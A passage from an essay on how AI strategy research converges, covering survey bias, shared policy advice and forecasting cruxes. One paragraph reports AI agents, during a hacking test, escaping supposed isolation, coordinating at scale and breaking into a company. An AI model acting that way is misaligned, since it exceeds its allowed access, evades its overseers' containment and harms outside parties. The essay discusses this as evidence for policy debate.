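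The experts and superforecasters converged by Chalmers's definition, because the dominant answer at the end had gained support. Whether they converged on the truth will be unclear until about 2040, and nine months is a short period.

Another question, which was easier to check, was about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a given success rate. When the panel began answering, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven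 months left in the year. The three medians were within half an hour of each other, but all of them were probably too low.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same error on a larger scale. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow, and Todd said the same of his own. Voting or averaging removes errors that go in different directions but keeps an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. In the jury theorem's terms, adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have helped.

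### Whether the respondents are selected for sharing a view

Critics can object that these surveys find agreement because they ask people who already agree. Schuett and colleagues concede that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who did not. Eleven of the 33 respondents they named worked at Google DeepMind. Rethink Priorities looked for people who knew about longtermist AI governance, the same part of the field that Muehlhauser had described. O'Brien and colleagues began recruiting with the first authors of papers in their own catalogue of research areas. Every area under fairness, privacy, ethics or accountability received too few ratings to be ranked.

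Small biases in who is invited and who replies can add up to a large one. Suppose a field of 100 people is evenly split over a proposal. A research team knows more of the supporters, so it invites 40 of them and 20 opponents. Supporters are also keener to answer, so 60% of them reply compared with 40% of opponents. The team receives 24 replies in favour and 8 against, and reports 75% support. If it later widens its list, support will seem to fall even though nobody has changed their mind. This effect could partly explain Muehlhauser's impression that consensus had declined as more people gained experience.

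Surveyors can reply that they can partly measure selection. The simplest check is to assume that everyone who did not answer disagreed. In the survey of safety practices, the most popular items had 98% agreement, or 50 of the 51 respondents. If all 41 nonrespondents had disagreed, support would have been 50 out of 92, or 54%, still a majority. For a practice with the average level of agreement, about 43 people agreed, and the same assumption lowers support to 47%. The test is harsh, since it is very unlikely that every nonrespondent disagreed. It also cannot show majority support when fewer than half reply. Even if all 107 respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey had agreed on a goal, they would be only 47% of the people approached, and in the research priorities survey the figure would be about 10%.

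A second check is to compare respondents with different backgrounds. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from AI companies gave the safety practices an average of 1.54, those from civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. The mix of respondents therefore affected the result, but academics still averaged slightly more than "somewhat agree". In a study of economic forecasts, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public how likely they thought slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. The investment writer Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, says the groups gave rather similar answers but disagreement within each group was large. If that is right, surveying a different profession would not have changed the overall picture much.

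Following the same people over time also helps. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the change in its impact forecasts only from people who had answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new panel members cannot have caused the shift towards the electricity level.

None of these checks covers people who were never invited. Someone who considers the whole subject misguided probably hasn't published on it, and so won't be on a list of its experts. A surveyor can widen the list but must still decide who belongs to the field, and that decision affects how much agreement the survey finds. Philosophers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Chalmers allows that a group such as the logical empiricists may have converged among themselves, perhaps even on the truth, while the rest of the profession did not follow.

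Even so, selection does not always make a group wrong. Leaders of AI companies chose their work and have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so they are easy to discount. By Todd's scoring, they were only slightly too optimistic, and anyone who had expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done fairly well.

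## Convergence as stable recommendations for action

AI macrostrategists do their research to guide choices, and people can often make a good choice before researchers agree on the argument for it. A minister deciding whether to require outside audits of AI models doesn't need to know which forecaster is right about the risk if all of them would tell her to require the audits. For her purposes, the field has converged when every view that serious researchers still hold leads to the same advice, and that advice doesn't change as evidence arrives. This definition suits a field whose members seldom find out who was right, because they can give stable advice before they can resolve their disagreements.

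A sceptic who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk held a strong version of this view. The participant argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance of it should lead to the same policy response, since both are far too high. The threshold rule from the worked example shows when this is true. Acting when p is above H/(B + H) is the same as acting when

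B/H > (1 − p)/p.

Someone at 1% therefore needs the gain from a measure to be more than 99 times its cost, and someone at 25% needs it to be more than 3 times. Both will support a measure whose gain is 200 times its cost, but only the person at 25% will support one whose gain is 50 times its cost. The two groups in the study ended further apart, at 0.12% and 20%. By the same rule, the sceptics would need a ratio of about 830 and the worried group a ratio of 4, so they would disagree about a wide range of measures.

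Two people can also agree that a measure is worthwhile and want very different amounts of it. Suppose each doubling of a safety budget removes the same share of the original risk. The benefit of the last dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by the money already spent, so the best budget is proportional to the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 25% would want to spend 25 times as much as someone who puts it at 1%.

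### Agreement on what to do without agreement on why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how courts decide cases when judges disagree about basic principles. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a result without sharing the general theory that would justify it. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

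Sunstein distinguished these agreements by what people agree on. They may agree on a general principle but dispute what it means in practice, as legislators do when they require safety rules to be "feasible" and leave an agency to decide what is feasible. They may agree on a less general principle, such as the rule that government may restrict speech only when it poses a clear and present danger, but dispute what justifies it and whether it protects a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan. Or they may agree on who should win a particular case and on a modest reason for that result. Sunstein was most interested in this last kind because judges have to decide particular cases.

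Agreement guides action only when it is about specific recommendations. The vaguer statements in the survey of safety practices are agreements on general principles.

Sunstein thought agreements on particular cases had several advantages. Busy people can reach them. The losing side loses one decision without hearing that its deepest beliefs are wrong, and may win the next time. Because nobody has settled on a complete theory, people can change their minds as they meet new facts. But he warned that agreement does not make a result good. Everyone might agree on the meaning of a rule that forbids anyone under twenty to work, and the rule would still be unjust and inefficient. He was also writing mainly about judges, and thought large theories had a proper place in democratic politics. AI macrostrategists differ from judges because working out the larger theory is part of their job.

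He opened his lecture with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on ultimate ones. Muehlhauser found nearly the reverse in AI governance, where people who all wanted to prevent a catastrophe could not agree on intermediate goals. Supporters of an endangered species law all expect it to protect species but value that for different reasons. By contrast, Muehlhauser's colleagues disagreed about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk, and setting theory aside does not resolve that kind of disagreement.

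Where people do expect the same effects, the idea works better, and AI policy researchers have applied it to a split in their own field. Some worry mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about far more capable systems in the future. Both groups could support limits on using AI to manipulate people, the first to protect privacy and autonomy, and the second to stop a government or company from fixing its own values in place for generations. They might also agree on rules for military AI and norms for publishing risky research. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s are an encouraging precedent. They agreed closely on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. But one success doesn't show that unity was the cause, and a missile treaty is a much narrower goal than most in AI strategy.

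Such agreements also have drawbacks. If nobody has written down an agreement's limits, it may collapse at the first case that divides the parties. Two groups that quickly agree on one policy may also end a discussion that would have led them both to a better one. The worst result is an agreement on a phrase like "responsible AI development", because the parties then stop debating without having agreed on a policy.

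### Methods for finding advice that survives disagreement

Sunstein described how people reach such agreements in courts. Planners have methods for seeking them deliberately, including robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Lempert designed it for "deep uncertainty", where the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. That includes sign uncertainty. Planners usually predict future conditions, choose the best decision for them, and then check how sensitive the choice is to the prediction. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed strategy, test it against many possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and revise it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, described the aim as better decisions rather than better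 predictions, and warned that pursuing predictions can be dangerous on problems like climate change.

In the earlier example, two of the five researchers turned against the safety requirement when they learned that it would push AI development abroad. An analyst who found this weakness might redesign the requirement to cover every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. Suppose this change lowers the gain from 9 to 8 and the cost from 4 to 2. The threshold falls from 31% to 2/(8 + 2), or 20%, and the researcher at 30% supports the requirement again. The most worried researcher, at 90%, now expects 7.0 units from it instead of 7.7, but one more colleague will defend it.

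An analysis can vary people's values as well as their forecasts. In *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty*, Lempert (2014) proposed starting from a wide range of ethical and epistemological views, finding which combinations change the ranking of the options, and seeking consensus on actions that do well across many of those views.

The method depends on having a model that links actions to results. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the mix of munitions that a military should buy, where planners can calculate what each weapon does in each kind of war. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law would affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. An analyst can run a model thousands of times with different numbers and still miss a side effect that its designer left out.

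Lempert and colleagues also use robust decision making to evaluate adaptive strategies, which are designed to change over time. In adaptive policy pathways, a related method from Dutch water management, planners specify the conditions under which each measure will stop working, what could replace it, and what to monitor so they can switch in time. If a dike protects a town until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, and a storm barrier takes 15 years to build, the town has to commit to the barrier when the rise reaches 45 centimetres.

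AI planners would need much earlier warnings because AI changes much faster than the sea. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, and a safeguard that takes two years to build must be ready when systems can complete a month of human work, about 160 hours. Task length would double six times in two years, so planners would have to start building when systems can complete tasks of 160/64, or 2.5, hours. On these invented numbers, the Mythos result of just over three hours that METR published in May 2026 would already be past that point.

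In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) looked for advice that people with different values could accept. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in general, should change policy, whatever someone's present views are. They called this a "vector field" approach because a vector field gives a direction of movement at every starting point. For example, if someone now gives economic equality weight X, the aim is to find a simple function f such that f(X) is the weight that person should give it in a world about to build superintelligence.

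Suppose three governments give the prevention of AI races a weight of 10, 40 and 70 out of 100, and the prospect of superintelligence gives each a reason to add 15. They are still 60 points apart, but all of them should move in the same direction. If each ideology needed a different recommendation, the result would be only what Bostrom and colleagues call a "lookup table", with no shared direction. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, two rivals might each have more reason to attack the other, but neither would welcome advice that both attack more.

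They found several shared directions, including more work on AI safety, a share of the benefits for everyone, and institutions that can change their rules to suit new circumstances. One recommendation applies only if a failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe. In that case, someone should take drastic stabilising measures in time, perhaps including intensive global surveillance. Many people who would reject that surveillance outright might accept this conditional recommendation, and then argue about whether its condition holds.

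The list is less helpful on whether AI progress should be faster or slower, the question that divided Muehlhauser's colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues include both speedy progress and safety among the desirable properties of policy, and note that people who care a lot about their own survival may want superintelligence soon enough to benefit from its medicine. They also assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence may arrive this century, so anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to move in the directions they recommend.

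### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two groups who disagree on that assumption have tried to write down the advice they share. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within about a decade, with very rapid progress once AI systems automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, like that brought by electricity and the internet.

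That July, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a list of points of agreement, which Narayanan and Kapoor revised with three *AI 2027* co-authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen) until it represented their views. They published it in Asterisk in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

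The six authors' agreements depend on the term "strong AGI", which they use for AI systems that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. All six agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology at all.

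They gave the following advice on policy:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should have legal protection.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing and to evaluate models themselves.
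- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid gain in abilities inside a company whose AI systems have taken over its research.
- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, or pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and should not rely on alignment research as the only defence.

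They also agreed that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good.

The advice on secrecy is an incompletely theorized agreement on a fairly specific policy. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will cause an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent one. Both sides think that rapid, secret improvement in AI abilities would be dangerous, and that openness about AI development would be useful even if this never happened. Unlike the people in Mongin's bridge example, they want the same result from the policy, but they disagree about how likely it is to be needed.

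They still disagreed about what protects people from strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment helps, but that other controls on AI systems will also help manage the effects of their use. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept this for weaker systems but expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider solving alignment extremely important for strong AGI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier AI Futures Project reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, they and their colleagues rejected six claims, including that control without alignment is enough and that people should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate.

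The dispute affects what people should do now, even though it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed or was no longer useful, so in principle both groups know what would bring them to agree. But if alignment takes many years to solve, anyone who waits for strong AGI before changing their priorities will do so too late. The two groups' agreement is a reason for a government to require audits this year, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should spend a tenth or most of its budget on alignment.

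### The shared forecasts after eleven months

The six authors also made joint forecasts, which events had begun to test by early October 2026. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on all the standard benchmarks, including version 3 of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles. The best score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released that version in March 2026. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of the task. The forecast looks good so far, but it would be hard to prove wrong because it only claimed that the result was possible.

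Narayanan and Kapoor had added that benchmarks measure useful ability poorly, and later evidence about one of the benchmarks that the authors named supports them. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, reports that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions.

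Two other forecasts look weaker. One was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, however, and the researchers who had posed the questions still rejected both results. Whether the forecast fails will probably depend on whether people count mathematics as science and how much human direction they allow in an independent discovery.

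The authors also expected AI to function mostly as a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods, until strong AGI existed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It is hard to call this tool use, though nobody claims the agents were strong AGI.

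The advice has held up better than this forecast. Outside investigation, prompt reporting of incidents and distrust of every AI system all look wiser since the Hugging Face attack. The attack also bears on the question that divided the authors, but doesn't settle it. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view can argue that if isolation fails with today's agents, it will certainly fail with superhuman ones, while someone who shares Narayanan's can argue that OpenAI's isolation was badly built and that engineers can build it better.

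Their remaining forecasts are still open. They thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that people would still do most jobs then. The AGI forecast was a close call for the *AI 2027* team, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. On jobs, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no widespread losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

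### Cheap advice and inertia

A critic could say that the two groups agreed on whatever required little sacrifice from them. Nothing on their list would require nearly as much sacrifice as slowing AI development, which they did not recommend. The threshold rule predicts this. If a measure requires almost no sacrifice compared with its possible benefit, nearly everyone is above its threshold, and they will agree on it even if none of them has learned anything from the others.

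Inexpensive policies with a high ratio of benefit to cost are still worth adopting. But the objection is right that agreement on them shows progress only if people used to disagree. There is a little evidence of earlier disagreement about government capacity. In 2021, Muehlhauser had seen no consensus on the goal of equipping decision-makers for a crisis, and all six authors supported a similar goal. They are not the people he had talked to, though, so this may not reflect any change of mind.

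Researchers can also easily give advice that is burdensome for others to follow. All six authors said that developers should have to be transparent. The accord on AI that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provided for an external auditor but was voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Audits have broad support, but requiring companies to accept them may have less.

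Advice can also stay the same because nobody reconsiders it, as one of Sunstein's own examples shows. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but there was no evidence linking detailed changes in punishment to changes in crime. The commission therefore based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had given in the past. This produced agreement and removed extreme sentences, but Sunstein concedes that the old sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice.

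Recommendations in AI strategy may stay the same out of inertia, since funders may keep recommending the work their grantees already do and researchers may defend goals they have built careers on. An outsider can distinguish inertia from justified stability by asking whether anyone has seriously tried to overturn the advice, and whether researchers change related advice when they find a good reason. Alignment research does fairly well on this test. In 2014, Bostrom wanted faster progress on the problem of controlling advanced AI. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted investment in alignment, though they doubt most of the reasons that made the problem seem urgent to him. Over the same period, researchers reversed narrower advice, such as the recommendation Watney described about putting alignment research into training text. Since they were willing to abandon one way of pursuing the goal,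 they are probably not keeping the goal out of habit alone.

### Bostrom's chain of reversals

Even advice that has survived every argument so far might not survive the next one. Bostrom showed how far this can go with the question of whether to vote in a national election:

1. Vote, because it helps the better candidate to win.
2. Stay at home, because one vote almost never decides an election.
3. Vote, because the winner will affect millions of lives, so even a chance of one in several million is worth the trip.
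4. Stay at home, because your vote matters only if the election is close. In that case about half of the voters are choosing the worse candidate, so either the candidates are almost equally good or voters are very bad at judging them.
5. Vote, because you are a better judge than the typical voter.
6. Stay at home, because almost everyone believes that about themselves.
7. Vote, because anyone who has reasoned this far must be unusual.
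8. Stay at home, because someone so unusual has more important things to do.
9. Vote, because your friends will think you disloyal if you don't, and you will lose influence that you could have used for good.

He went on to suggest that explaining all this to the friends might impress them and increase his influence.

His nanotechnology example also goes beyond the earlier reasons for starting a project soon. Superintelligent AI might protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to protect them from AI, so it would be better for AI to come first. That is a reason to oppose funding for nanotechnology. But scientists would resent the opponents, who might then lose the chance to persuade them to add safeguards. On that argument, it is better to befriend the scientists than to oppose them.

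Bostrom thought such chains were most likely when people try to do the most good over the very long term. Billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives, and others can learn from the results, but nobody has had comparable feedback on attempts to improve the far future. He also thought humanity might be near a turning point, close enough to see some of the things that will shape the future but too far away to know what to do about them. Both explanations apply to AI macrostrategy.

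He drew a practical conclusion, which was to change one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to require. A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the best current argument says that a policy is worth 10 units, and that two more arguments remain undiscovered, each with a 30% chance of reversing the sign and leaving the size unchanged. The policy is still good if neither argument reverses it or both do:

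(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58.

Its expected value is therefore (0.58 × 10) − (0.42 × 10) = 1.6 units, less than a sixth of what it seemed to be. This is still positive, so the advice is still to adopt the policy. But adopting it is no longer worthwhile if it means losing 2 units of value elsewhere or ruling out a better option later. Undiscovered arguments therefore weaken the case for demanding, irreversible actions much more than the case for undemanding, reversible ones, which is a better reason to recommend undemanding actions than their popularity.

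### Advice that allows for reversal

One reply to Bostrom's problem is to make the advice conditional. As the worked example showed, new evidence can change the recommended action without changing the rule behind it. *AI 2027* argues against letting AI systems control critical systems now, but says that handing over important decisions may make sense once developers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. If developers showed this, the recommendation would change from no to yes, and a survey that asked only for yes or no would record a reversal even though the rule had stayed the same.

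Some conditional recommendations, such as "do whatever has the best consequences", are so general that nothing could overturn them, but they don't help anyone choose. Bostrom made a similar point about signposts, his term for quantities that people might try to increase or reduce. A good signpost has to be visible from afar, so that people can tell whether an action moves towards it, and they also need good reason to think that moving towards it is desirable. Expected value meets only the second requirement, while the number of people in a room meets only the first. Rules involve the same trade-off. "Expand AI's role when it is safe" is more stable than "expand it when auditors have found no serious failure in a year of tests", but only the second specifies what an official should check.

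A further reply is to prefer measures that people can undo. Suppose a law will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm in each of the next ten years, and everyone will know which after the first year. If the law is permanent, it will do 100 units of good or 100 of harm, so a legislator should support it only if she thinks it more than 50% likely to be good. If it expires after a year unless the legislature renews it, a good law still does 100 units of good, while a bad one does only 10 units of harm. The threshold falls to

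10/(100 + 10) = 9%.

Someone who is 90% sure that the law is harmful should be willing to try it. Adding the expiry date lets people who would otherwise disagree strongly agree to try the law, without changing anyone's beliefs about it.

Inertia can undo most of this. Suppose the law continues unless the legislature repeals it, and legislators repeal a bad law only half the time. A bad law then does 10 + (0.5 × 90), or 55, units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to 55/155, or about 35%. The example also assumes that the harm becomes visible within a year. Some effects of AI policy, such as a shift of development to countries with weaker rules, might take much longer to notice. Other actions cannot be reversed. For example, a company that publishes a model's internal parameters cannot take them back if they prove dangerous.

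Audits, incident reports and government expertise provide useful information whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They help most if someone can act on what they reveal. Audit findings are useless to a funder who would make the same grants regardless, and extra time helps little if nobody uses it to prepare. Besides caution and more analysis, Bostrom recommended building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, but added that a new crucial consideration might show even that to be wrong.

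## Convergence as fewer and better-posed disagreements

In one sense, a field converges when its disagreements become fewer or better posed, even if researchers still can't agree on an answer or on what to do. X and Y in the worked example began and ended 63 points apart on the probability of an AI catastrophe, but by the end they had one disagreement instead of two, and it was clear what to study to bring them together. A question is well posed if it is precise enough that the parties agree on what would count as an answer. "Is AI dangerous?" is not well posed, but "Will an independent evaluator conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off?" comes much closer.

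Making disagreements more precise may be the most useful kind of progress for a young field. A vague quarrel can last for decades because both sides can fit almost any event into their story. That is harder for people who have said in advance which event would change their minds, and by how much. A funder can also pay someone to answer a precise question. Researchers can make this kind of progress before anyone knows who is right.

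Other disciplines have tried to do this deliberately through adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together, often with a neutral umpire. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said that it was complicated. One scholar explained that the studies had shown when the collaborator's intuition held and when the scholar's own did, so both sides knew more about where each theory applied, though neither had won.

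### Mapping the disagreements

Carrick Flynn, of the Future of Humanity Institute, made an early case for this kind of work in a 2017 essay on careers in AI policy and strategy. He thought few people could yet do useful research in the field because its questions were tangled together and poorly defined. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work of separating these questions so that other people could work on them. The essay left most of this work to others.

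In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in AI alignment, showing how the hypotheses depended on one another and which research programmes relied on them. From 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project built on the diagram and turned it into an initial software model, designed to let people enter their own probability estimates and see what those estimates implied.

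*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, breaks down the arguments that guests made about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. This is useful because disagreements over each kind of premise are resolved differently. Researchers can check a factual premise. A disagreement over a definition may be a verbal dispute, which exists only because the parties use a word differently. Data about AI can't settle a moral premise by itself.

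A map shows where people disagree, but not which disagreements matter most. Two people may argue fiercely about a hypothesis even if settling it would change neither of their conclusions. Someone has to ask them which questions would change their conclusions.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months arguing about threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments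 for the risk, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

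Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and questioned outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

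| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and governments had begun to react. So at least half of the movement in that group had little to do with what the sceptics had said. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the other side depends on the statistic.

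Misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain why eight weeks didn't do more to reduce the disagreement between the two groups. When the organisers asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides, each group described the other's case much as the other group did. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for the risk were mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the other side pointed to fast progress, an unsolved alignment problem and commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

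The project therefore produced almost no consensus, but it did make the disagreement better posed. Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of it to how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. On timing, the concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

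### Measuring how much a crux matters

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that events could settle by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each one. The organisers also ran a slower round for a few questions, with about an hour for each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the organisers worked out how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

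They then calculated the value of information, which is how far the answer to a question would, on average, change one person's belief. It depends on the size of the change and on how likely the person thinks each answer is, so an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen has little value. Rosenberg and colleagues gave this example of a strong crux for someone who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the event will happen, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it does not happen, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two outcomes have to average out to her present belief:

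(0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25%.

If they averaged 22%, she would already have a reason to lower her estimate to 22%.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured these changes on a logarithmic scale, because they think that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a move from 15% to 18%. Their figures match a standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

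with logarithms to base 10. H is zero when someone is certain and largest when p is 50%. The value of information is the uncertainty someone has now minus the uncertainty she expects to have after the answer. In the example, H is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%, so the value is

0.244 − (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264) = 0.013.

Knowing the outcome in advance would remove all 0.244, so this question is worth about 5% as much. The likelier answer would leave her slightly less certain than before, and nearly all of the value comes from the one-in-five chance of good news. For at least half of the people in each group, the best question on the list was worth 5% to 10% as much as knowing the outcome.

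A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how far an answer would narrow the gap between two people on average, for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The value is negative if an answer would tend to drive the pair apart. The best shared crux was the question about copying, acquiring resources and avoiding deactivation, which they expected METR or a similar evaluator to answer. When the pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that this question would remove, the middle pair is two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

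| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of the finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. To combine these, the organisers took the geometric mean of the odds, √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of about 22.2%. The average gap after the answer would then be

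(0.222 × 30.3) + (0.778 × 19.2) = 21.7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues report a remaining gap of 21.48 points because they calculated a 5.35% reduction in disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applied that percentage to the original 22.7 points. By either method, resolving the best shared crux that 22 people found in eight weeks would close about a twentieth of the gap.

Blake and Yael's views would move closer together only if the evaluator found nothing, because Yael would then worry less while Blake would hardly change. If it found the abilities, their views would move further apart.

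The expected narrowing depends on their different estimates of how likely the finding is. Yael's two possible beliefs average 22.9%, where Yael began. If Blake had also put the chance of the finding at 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. In general, two people who agree on how likely each answer is can't expect the answer to bring them closer. The best shared cruxes are therefore questions whose answers people disagree about but whose implications they agree on. In an ideal case imagined by Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ only because Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely and Bob thinks 44%. In 2030, they will agree almost completely.

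### Why the groups had different cruxes

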